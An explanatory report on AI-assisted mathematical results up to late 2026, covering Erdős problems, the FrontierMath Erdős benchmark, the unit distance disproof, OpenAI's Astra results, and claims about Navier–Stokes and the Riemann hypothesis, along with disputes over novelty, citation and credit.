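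However, Liu identifies the problem as Problem 3 on the first day of China's 2012 team selection test, one of the exams that choose the country's olympiad team. A question the site called open had therefore been set for school students almost fourteen years earlier. Developers train models on contest problems and their solutions, so GPT-5.2 Pro may well have seen a solution to this one. It may instead have worked out the identity itself, since the steps are short and use only school algebra. We can't tell which happened from the proof alone, but the result was not new in either case. The Lean check could not reveal this, because it tests only whether a proof is correct.

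### Problem 728

The solution to Problem 728 has held up better. Erdős and three coauthors asked how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the factorial 1 × 2 × … × n. Easy examples exist with huge a and b, so the intended question keeps both well below n. The answer from GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle was that the gap can be close to any chosen multiple of the logarithm of n, for infinitely many n.

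*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translated the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics. It sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the gap is k. For the condition to hold, the number of ways to choose k things from m + k must divide B(m), the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. With k = 2, this works for m = 5, because 21 divides 252, but fails for m = 4, because 15 doesn't divide 70.

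A classical theorem by Ernst Kummer explains the difference. A prime p divides B(m) as many times as there are carries when m is added to itself in base p. In base 3, the number 4 is written 11, and doubling it produces no carry, so 3 doesn't divide 70. The number 5 is written 12, and doubling it produces two carries, so 3 divides 252 twice.

It is therefore enough to find an m where, for each prime p, the number of carries is at least the number of times p divides any one of the k numbers after m. This always holds for primes above 2k. For smaller primes, a typical m has many digits large enough to force a carry, and a very high power of p rarely divides a number just after m. The proof counts the values of m between M and 2M that have too few carries or have one of the next k numbers divisible by too high a power of p. When M is large, these values don't fill the range, so at least one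 suitable m remains.

On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a first proof, but the problem's wording on the site was vague, and participants in the site's forum decided that he had solved only part of the intended problem. The next day he asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had agreed on. Aristotle turned the response into a formal proof by 6 January. Some participants thought a person had suggested a key observation, but Barreto said that nobody had, and Tao vouched for the result as the AI's own. People still contributed by clarifying the question, which was ambiguous as originally written.

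KoishiChan, a forum participant who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was said to have solved, searched for an earlier solution to this problem and found none. The result is therefore probably new, but it uses a known method. In 2015 Carl Pomerance used Kummer's theorem and the near-random behaviour of digits to show that, for each fixed k, m + k divides B(m) for almost all m. Older published solutions to a related Erdős problem also use similar ideas. The new proof lets k grow with m and replaces m + k with a more complicated divisor.

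When forum participants asked Pomerance about the proof on 11 January, he replied that a change to his own argument should give a similar result. He soon wrote up this modified argument, which gave a slightly stronger result than the AI's. Liu calls the problem "open but minor" and its solution an application of known methods. On the earlier novelty scale, the solution applies a known technique to a new problem, with some adaptation.

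AI systems solved Problems 729 and 401 within the next five days. Sothanaphan later showed that small changes to the same argument solve both, so the three announced solutions rely on roughly one idea.

### Aletheia, the community wiki and a search in Lean

Before it attempted the First Proof questions, Google DeepMind's Aletheia went through 700 problems listed as open on Bloom's site. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng 2026) describes a two-stage process in which AI screened the proposed solutions and human experts then judged whether the remaining ones were correct and new. The process addressed 13 problems. Five solutions seemed to be new, and for the other eight problems the process found an earlier solution in the literature.

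Liu counts four new solutions rather than five. Such counts are provisional, because an earlier paper containing a solution may still turn up. Jiang and colleagues also warn against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 includes both proofs and solutions found in the literature, and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were open. Feng concluded that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Feng also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without recognizing the source, and the codes example fits that description.

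A community wiki recorded AI work on the problems until the end of June 2026. Jiang and colleagues counted the different problems in each of its categories:

| Type of work | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI alone, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| AI alone, comparable earlier work found afterwards | 24 |
| AI alone, building on comparable work already known | 37 |
| People and AI together | 116 |
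| Literature search | 77 |
| Formalization of a proof or result | 184 |
| Rewriting | 9 |
| Computation | 3 |

"Alone" means that the wiki's contributors considered the human involvement insignificant. Problems like 397 fall into the second category, which is almost half the size of the first, and some of the 57 may yet join them. The table doesn't show 57 solved problems, because the wiki mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones. One problem can appear in several categories, and the wiki doesn't record how many problems people tried without success.

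Tsoukalas and colleagues avoided the last weakness by running an AI proof search on a fixed list, all 353 statements of Erdős problems that an open collection called Formal Conjectures then had in Lean. The search resolved nine statements. Adamczewski and Bloom found that these came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. The result for a fifth depends on which definition of "density" Erdős meant, and the problem is still open under one reading. The search settled two of the three parts of Problem 12, and only a variant of Problem 138.

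### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom had criticized the use of his website as a benchmark because the problems vary so much in difficulty and in how much effort people have put into them. He thought many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture (Problem 90). With FrontierMath Erdős, he tried to choose problems of that quality in advance.

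From the 652 problems still open in August 2026, he chose 68 conjectures from 65 problems, including several that carried large prizes. His main criterion was that a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He concedes that the choice is personal and leans towards his own interests.

Each model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It had one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours, with no internet access. It could use mathematical software and offline copies of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A separate program then checked that the proof was valid and that the model had not altered the statement or added assumptions.

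A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. In some of the failures, the model may have found a correct argument but been unable to write it in Lean, since the argument can depend on standard theorems that Lean's library lacks.

Astra's first success was Problem 126, which concerns the sums of all pairs in a set of n whole numbers. The problem is to determine how many different primes must divide at least one of these sums. For 1, 3 and 5, the sums are 4, 6 and 8, and only the primes 2 and 3 divide them. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the number of primes grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n, and Erdős later asked for a proof of any faster growth. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n, up to a constant factor. For a million numbers, the logarithm is about 14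 and the square root is 1,000.

The second was Problem 74, about networks of points joined by lines. The points of some networks can be coloured with just two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if any n of its points became two-colourable after the removal of a few lines, however slowly the permitted number of removals grew with n. Astra proved them wrong by showing that three colours are always enough if the permitted number grows slowly enough.

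OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testers' software charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half of Astra's actual prices. Astra therefore had almost twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by not counting a third success, on Problem 1, which had actually cost $405. The two successes they counted cost $218 and $247. Astra might have worked differently if the software had used the correct prices, but the error can't explain why the other four models solved nothing.

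### The extra attempts

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts at the same problems, with larger budgets and different settings. They report these separately, because the other models had no such chance. Including the benchmark run, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
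| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Of the 63 conjectures that Astra never resolved, 56 had at least two complete attempts each. But it resolved the problems behind its two official successes every time it tried them, so those successes were not lucky.

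Problem 1, which dates from 1931, may be the oldest of Erdős's open problems. The problem is to find how small the largest of n numbers can be if no two selections from them have the same total. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough.

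### What an open problem leaves to copy

These solutions are much less likely to have been copied than the solution to Problem 397. Mathematicians had worked on most of the benchmark's problems for decades, so a forgotten proof is less likely than for an obscure problem. Nobody knew of a proof of any of them in August 2026, so a model whose training data ends before then can't have learned one. The same can't be said of later models, because their training data may include the five solutions.

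The ingredients of a proof may be available even when the complete proof is not. Astra could draw on techniques in its training data and look up more in the offline papers. Its three different proofs for Problem 126 all use elementary methods, so the new part may be how those methods are combined.

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, shows how hard this is to judge. According to the conjecture, a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 lines must contain every tree with k points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. For k = 3, this means that if there are more than n/2 lines, at least two must share a point. This case is obvious, because n/2 separate lines already use all n points.

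Astra's proof takes every possible order of the n points, counts the points joined to the first one in each order, and adds up the counts. If the network has m lines, the total is 2m(n − 1)!, because either end of a line can come first and the other n − 1 points can follow in any order. Induction shows that if some tree with k points is missing from the network, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Together these give m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a network with more lines than that must contain the tree.

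The proof may recombine known ideas, but not in a routine way. Counting the same thing in two ways is one of the most common techniques in combinatorics, and mathematicians who knew it had been trying to prove this conjecture for more than sixty years. Astra had to choose what to count and find the induction that bounds it.

Bloom's summaries are provisional, and he says mathematicians have not yet properly digested the proofs. He considers the proof of Problem 571 the most difficult of the five. Others had already proved many special cases of that problem, and he expects it to take some time to work out how much Astra's proof relies on their work.

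## Open problems settled in 2026 and the papers behind the proofs

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of the three successes that Bloom exempts from his complaint about obscure problems. OpenAI and Anthropic later announced solutions to other well-known problems. Critics mostly accepted that these problems had been open. They argued about how much the proofs drew on earlier papers, whether OpenAI had credited those papers, and whether unpublished work had reached one of its models.

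### Erdős's grid and its replacement

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by using a longer distance within the grid. From any point of a whole-number grid, eight steps, such as 1 across and 2 up, have length √5. Sixteen have length √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and 32 have length √1,105. Shrinking the grid so that √1,105 becomes 1 leaves each point far from the edge with 32 others at distance 1.

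The pattern comes from the primes 5, 13 and 17, which leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each extra prime of this kind doubles the number of steps but also lengthens them, so the grid needs many more points. The number of pairs grows as n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, and offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, has an exponent of 4/3.

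OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that its model had found arrangements with a fixed exponent above 1. The model started from a standard view of Erdős's grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Here 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and choosing one factor from each such pair produces different steps of the same length. Erdős used more and more primes in one number system, while the model kept the primes fixed and used ever larger number systems, called number fields, in which each of those primes splits into more pairs of factors.

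Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified proof that needs only one prime:

1. In a suitable number field of degree 2f, the prime breaks into f pairs of factors. There are k + 1 ways to divide k copies between the two factors of a pair, so there are (k + 1)^f combinations in total.
2. These combinations yield at least (k + 1)^f ÷ r^(2f) numbers of absolute value 1, which serve as steps of length 1. Here r is a measure of the field's complexity.
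3. A theorem by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich supplies fields in which f is as large as desired but r never exceeds 510,510.
4. The proof collects numbers from the field that lie within fixed limits and plots them in the plane. There are at most A^f points and, up to a factor of 2, at least B^f pairs at distance 1. A large enough k makes B bigger than A, so the number of pairs exceeds the number of points by a fixed power.

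The constants in this version give an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, a Princeton mathematician and one of the coauthors, has since raised it to 1.014.

### What nine mathematicians made of the proof

OpenAI's Sellke and Sawhney asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, to check the proof, and he was soon convinced. He and eight others then wrote the simplified version, which is a few pages long and assumes a semester or two of graduate number theory.

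According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex to improve the exposition. OpenAI said it had not built a scaffold to search for proofs or aimed the model at this problem, so the objection that a scaffold explains the success is weak here. Reporting bias is harder to rule out, because OpenAI was running the model on a collection of Erdős problems and did not report the number of failures.

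Most of the ideas in the proof were already known. Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ones to Golod and Shafarevich, to a counting argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, and to work by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna on number fields in which chosen primes split. Coding theorists had also used the same kind of infinite sequence of fields. The new step was to let the degree of the field grow in this problem.

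Sawin explains why people had missed that step. In any single field, the natural generalization of Erdős's method only reproduces his old bound, so nothing suggests that changing the field will help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree and failed. He had thought of increasing the degree, but such constructions are hard to control and often don't work.

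The coauthors disagreed about how impressive this was. Bloom was very surprised by the result, but less so once he learned that the counterexample generalized Erdős's own construction. He wrote that to find it, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist with other number fields, and know enough class field theory to finish. Timothy Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He guessed that a few would be enough here, starting with "look for a counterexample", but he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. Arul Shankar credited the model with "original ingenious ideas".

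Melanie Matchett Wood believes that experts like her coauthors would have found a counterexample if somebody had assembled them and asked for one. She made this judgement after seeing the answer, and Tsimerman warns that it is tempting to call a finished proof obvious. On the novelty scale used earlier, the disproof is a new combination of known ideas. Bloom, Sawin and two others soon built on it in a paper that disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

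Wood also criticized the model's paper for not properly citing closely related work. She noted that mathematicians usually assume a person who omits such references didn't know the work, whereas a model is in some sense familiar with all of it. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, she said it would be "professional malpractice" for a person who knew the results to leave them out. Victor Wang thought the model's recorded reasoning probably showed that it had used the work of Hajir and his colleagues.

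### Counterexamples that anyone can check

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another. One such map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from its derivatives, is 1 everywhere, so the map preserves areas. Another polynomial map undoes it, turning (u, v) into (u − v², v). According to the conjecture, every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant can be undone by another polynomial map.

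Liu describes Alpöge's counterexample as a map of degree 7 in three dimensions. Its determinant is constant, but it sends different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case, which interests experts most, is still open.

A reader can check this result by multiplying out a three-by-three determinant and substituting two points into the map, without trusting Anthropic or following a long proof. Others confirmed the counterexample in the proof checker Isabelle within a day. The conjecture was so well known that an earlier counterexample is unlikely to have been overlooked, but readers can't tell from the formula how Alpöge and Claude divided the work.

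Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced a similar result on 12 August. They had found new Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of 1s and −1s where any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The announcement covered all twelve of the possible sizes below 2,000 for which no such matrix had been known, the smallest being 668. A short program can verify each matrix by checking every pair of rows.

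### Ten results from Astra

On 1 August OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of Astra, a month before GPT-6 Astra came out. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists new limits on sphere packing, the first non-sofic group, a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about operator algebras, and results that resolve three Erdős problems. OpenAI estimated that the tokens to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model produced a Lean proof of each result.

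In The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, Bloom called the results "big news" and more significant than the unit distance disproof. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success.

OpenAI originally said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". It removed this claim on 3 August, after mathematicians objected, particularly about two of the ten results. It now says only that each result resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem.

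### Sphere packing and Miller's charge of misconduct

The sphere packing problem is to fit equal balls together as densely as possible. Equal circles can cover at most about 90.7% of the plane, and equal balls can fill at most about 74% of three-dimensional space. Nobody knows the best density in 1,000 dimensions, so mathematicians prove upper limits on it. Astra's proof lowers the general limit for high dimensions, and The Next Web describes this as the first such improvement since 1978.

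Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, says OpenAI effectively plagiarized him. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, OpenAI's proof depends on an argument that first appeared in a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, but OpenAI presented it as its own in its paper. Miller accused the company of deliberately "running roughshod over the work of others" and said this pointed to research misconduct.

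The omission is a serious fault because it hides how much of the proof was already in print. Miller's complaint is about a step in the proof, so it doesn't make the new limit an old result. The evidence that the omission was deliberate is weaker. A model can reproduce an argument without naming its source, as GPT-5 apparently did with Alon's proof about codes, and OpenAI's staff may not have recognized this one. But they prepared the manuscript, so they were responsible for finding the source. An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

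### The non-sofic group

In mathematics, a group is a collection of reversible operations that can be done one after another. A group is sofic if shuffles of a finite set can imitate any finite part of it with as few errors as desired. For example, the whole numbers under addition are sofic. On a clock with a million hours, moving forward 2 hours and then 3 is the same as moving forward 5, and different small moves stay different. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and nobody had found a group that wasn't sofic.

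In *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, Fournier-Facio (2026) identifies the key step in Astra's proof. Suppose that a group G contains a subgroup Γ with property (T), a strong form of rigidity, and another subgroup J that commutes with Γ and shares only the identity with it. Suppose also that G is generated by Γ and some further elements that carry Γ into itself, one of which also carries J into Γ. Astra proved that if G is sofic, finite groups can copy every finite part of J exactly. It then found such a G in which J is Thompson's group V, for which these exact copies are known to be impossible, so G can't be sofic.

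The step builds on a 2016 paper by Gábor Kun and a 2019 paper by Kun and Andreas Thom. Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thinks experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved the step but might not have thought to state it. Many possible strengthenings of that paper's results are false or useless, and he suggests that AI models can try a great many of them.

Fournier-Facio also tested how much the rest of the proof mattered. Astra had built its group from Leavitt algebras, whose connection with Thompson's groups dates from 2004. He built a different non-sofic group without these algebras, using the same key step and otherwise only standard methods he had known before the announcement. This is good evidence that the key step was the main novelty. Thom called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary".

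The citation complaint here was mainly about OpenAI's announcement. Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas correctly in the paper, but he faulted the company's publicity for claiming that there had been no progress in a decade. Readers would have taken that claim to mean that the field was stuck, although the methods behind the key step had been published seven and ten years earlier. OpenAI could have defended the claim on the grounds that nobody had found a non-sofic group in that time, so the "main result" had not advanced.

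### Thom's conversations with ChatGPT

In Mastodon posts in September, Thom also raised the possibility that his unpublished work had reached the model, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), which relays a report by The Verge. He and his colleagues had been discussing mathematics with ChatGPT before OpenAI's announcement. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*, they discussed expander matching, which concerns ways of pairing points in highly connected networks and is part of the mathematics behind the proof.

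Notebookcheck reports that Thom emailed Sellke and Bubeck soon after the August announcement. He asked whether his conversations with ChatGPT had entered the training data and whether the model could look them up while it worked. Sellke replied, "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen." Thom considers this misleading because he thinks it answers only the question about direct access. He wants OpenAI to disclose the relevant data.

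Thom's evidence is circumstantial. The model had detailed knowledge of methods that he considered neither the most obvious nor the most promising route to a non-sofic group, but he and Kun had published such methods, so the model could have learned them from the papers. His case would be much stronger if the conversations contained something that appears in the proof but in no earlier paper, especially the statement of the key step. 凤凰网's *OpenAI再爆惊天丑闻，窃走20年成果，顶级数学家怒了* (2026) says in its headline that OpenAI stole 20 years of results, which goes far beyond this evidence.

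The suspicion is still reasonable, because OpenAI does train on ChatGPT conversations when users' settings allow it. In a separate dispute over its forced Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not accessed specific user data to solve the problem, but that it could not fully rule out that de-identified data from the use of its products had helped improve its models. Thom objects that removing a mathematician's name from a conversation leaves the mathematical idea in it. Only OpenAI can search its training data for his conversations, and it had not publicly addressed his posts when Notebookcheck reported on them.

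This complaint differs from the charge of missing citations. Anyone may build on a published paper, and OpenAI can add a missing reference. If Thom's private conversations supplied the key step, adding a reference wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI would have used his work without his consent and the model would not have found the step independently.

### The 722 manuscripts of October

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts listed OpenAI as the author and named no people. Liu reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, which gives a rough idea of how often it failed. OpenAI had not provided this information in May or August. The figures don't give an exact success rate because one problem can lead to several manuscripts.

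About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Those seventeen are about 2% of the 722 manuscripts, but 2% is not an estimate of the error rate, because a few days is too short a time to read them all. Liu also reports that OSVerify, a checking agent he presents as one of his group's systems, found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked in eleven of the manuscripts. He chose this example to show what the agent can do, so the eleven may not be typical.

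*What the Machine Invented* (2026) examines how new the methods in the release are. One manuscript gives a counterexample to Irving Kaplansky's zero-divisor conjecture, which concerns products of sums of group elements. Such a product can be zero even when neither factor is. For example, if g is not the identity and g² = 1, then (1 + g)(1 − g) = 0. Kaplansky conjectured that this can't happen in a group where no element except the identity gives the identity when multiplied by itself repeatedly. The model built two nonzero sums whose product contains every term an even number of times, so the product is zero in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. *What the Machine Invented* classes the argument as a combination of known ideas, except for one new step showing that the construction doesn't collapse.

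It gives more credit to a proof about F, another of Thompson's groups. The proof settles an old question by showing that F is not amenable, meaning roughly that averages over the group can't be defined consistently. It uses a published type of map that moves every point of an infinite-dimensional ball by at least some fixed distance. If F were amenable, the construction would force the map to leave some point almost where it was, which contradicts that property. The verdict is "leaning new", for a new use of a known tool. Both results come with Lean proofs.

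Follow-up papers have begun to identify earlier work behind the release. In *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group*, Sandhu and Thom (2026) build on one of the manuscripts and thank the mathematician Ian Agol for pointing out that earlier work by Dvir is relevant to its crucial interpolation argument. This connects one step to the literature but doesn't mean Dvir had already proved the result. GPT Astra helped draft Sandhu and Thom's paper, a month after Thom had publicly questioned OpenAI's use of his conversations.

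*Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) extends other results from the release. It reports that literature searches on 13 and 14 October found no earlier examples of the new kinds of group and algebraic element it describes. The searches mostly concerned the paper's own additions, so they provide little evidence about whether the 722 manuscripts were new.

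## Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize problems. By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. That autumn OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind July's Jacobian counterexample, claimed to have solved the Riemann hypothesis. Both problems are so famous that an old proof is unlikely to have been overlooked. Critics asked instead whether the Lean theorems matched the problems, whether rivals' unpublished work had reached a model, and how much of the thinking had been done by people.

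### Whether a smooth flow can break down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. They relate changes in a fluid's velocity to its existing motion, its pressure and its viscosity, the internal friction that evens out differences in speed. The Millennium problem is whether three-dimensional flows that start out smooth stay smooth forever, or whether the speed at some point can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up.

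A much simpler equation can blow up too. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square. After t seconds it equals 1/(1 − t), which is 10 after 0.9 seconds, 100 after 0.99 seconds and infinite after one second. If friction reduces the growth rate by twice the quantity, the quantity shrinks from the start. A fluid's motion can amplify itself in a similar way while viscosity damps it, and nobody knew whether viscosity always prevents blow-up in three dimensions.

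Clay's official statement of the problem, by Charles Fefferman, offers four alternatives, and proving any one would solve it. Under A and B, a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, either in unbounded space (A) or in a pattern that repeats in every direction (B). Under C and D, a flow can break down in those same two settings, and a smooth outside force is allowed.

### OpenAI's forced blow-up

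On 8 September OpenAI released a 166-page manuscript with a claimed proof of C and D. Diario TI's *OpenAI anuncia la resolución del problema de Navier-Stokes mediante IA* (2026) reports that an internal system more capable than GPT-6 Astra found the proof in 88 hours, with about 10,000 agents working at once. Writing and checking it in Lean with Astra took another 17 hours. El Colombiano's *ChatGPT resolvió uno de los problemas más difíciles de las matemáticas* puts the computing cost at several million dollars.

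For any flow that a mathematician writes down, the Navier–Stokes equations give the outside force that would produce it, so it is easy to invent a flow that blows up if the force may blow up too. The difficulty is to keep the force smooth, even at the moment of breakdown. In OpenAI's construction, the fluid starts at rest, and a vortex becomes narrower, longer and faster while its energy stays finite. *Navier-Stokes*, an article on the weather site Tempo.com, explains that terms in the equations become very large near the blow-up but cancel precisely. It adds that a decisive step came when the agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

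Sources disagree about whether this is the Millennium problem. Liu writes that it is not, because of the force, while the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) said that a major open problem "may finally have been resolved". A correct proof of C or D is sufficient under Clay's wording. Liu's distinction still matters mathematically, because A and B could both be true even if C and D are. A blow-up without a force would be a stronger result, since it would refute A or B and, because zero is a smooth force, also prove C or D.

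According to Liu, critics also questioned whether the formal statement in OpenAI's Lean proof, which has about 230,000 lines, captures the informal one. The formal statement has to define which forces are allowed and what counts as a solution. C and D are claims that no smooth solution exists, so too strict a definition of a solution would make them easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof. A mismatch wouldn't refute the 166-page manuscript, but readers would have to check it themselves.

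### Buckmaster, Alpöge and the dispute over credit

Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, posted their own AI-assisted proofs of forced blow-up for several simpler fluid equations, including Euler's. Tao (2026) explained their strategy on Mastodon. They add small, rapidly varying ripples to an existing flow, which amplifies the ripples exponentially until they dominate it. They then repeat the process with finer ripples. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach, but the forces they used were not completely smooth. Tao wrote that Alpöge and Buckmaster had to publish far earlier than planned.

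Buckmaster complained that OpenAI became interested in the problem only after news of their work spread, and that it used a similar approach. El Colombiano reports that OpenAI admitted concentrating its resources on Navier–Stokes after learning that others were exploring similar ideas. OpenAI denied seeing their work and said it had offered to share credit. Buckmaster also alleged that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a coauthor because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

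OpenAI's admission shows that people outside the company influenced its choice of problem. Knowing that experts are making progress on a famous problem is a valuable hint, since it suggests that an attempt is worth spending millions of dollars on. But the hint did not show which outcome to try to prove. According to the Tempo.com article, some groups of agents were asked to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a blow-up.

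The evidence that unpublished mathematics reached the model is much weaker. Buckmaster said that drafts of his research had passed through OpenAI's Codex, but that he did not know whether OpenAI had used them and was not accusing it of doing so. El Observador's *La IA asegura haber resuelto el problema matemático del milenio* reports that he and Alpöge had been developing their research for about a year. OpenAI said it began training the model in late August, so the timing doesn't rule out training on the drafts, and the company has conceded that it can't rule out some contribution from de-identified user data. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was public, so a similar approach is not evidence that the model had learned from the drafts.

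### The unforced claim of 20 November

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a blow-up with no outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes their method as a path experts had expected, that of using a computer to find an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales and then proving that an exact solution lies nearby.

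The equations allow such a repetition. If a flow pattern shrinks to half its size, its speeds double and it evolves four times as fast. Suppose each copy turns into another half as large, and the first takes one second to do so. The whole infinite sequence then takes 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3 seconds, and the speed grows without limit in that time.

AI contributed heavily to the proof, which comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean. Liu wrote in November that nobody had independently checked it and that the numerical part had not yet been released. Tao described the paper on the matching result for the Euler equations, by the same two mathematicians and Matei Coiculescu, as human-readable, but said the Navier–Stokes paper needed more work to become a proper, professionally written proof.

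### What the Riemann hypothesis says about primes

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the example of a standard formula that predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is off by only 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, a bound that Lowell Schoenfeld published in 1976 guarantees that this error is at most about 1.1 million. The bound stays fairly close to the square root of the highest number counted, however large that number is.

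The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to almost all complex numbers s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It is also zero at infinitely many other points, and the hypothesis says that all of these have real part 1/2. Each of these points adds a wave to the count of primes, and its real part determines how fast the wave grows. A real part above 1/2 would eventually cause much larger errors in estimates of that count.

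The generalized Riemann hypothesis is the same claim about related functions. Some of these, named after Dirichlet, describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, where each number is four more than the last.

### What the Lean community certified

Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a four-page note on the same day as the unforced Navier–Stokes claim. He found the proof with Claude and released it only in Lean. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

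The next day the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main library of mathematics, endorsed a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the statement expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The statement certified that the proof and the formal wording of the classical hypothesis are correct. More precisely, the hypothesis as Mathlib defines it follows from Lean's three standard axioms, with no added assumptions.

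Mathlib already contained the definition, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof. The definition is also only a few lines long, and anyone who knows the subject can read it. The certification is therefore more convincing than a Lean proof whose developers wrote their own statement of the problem.

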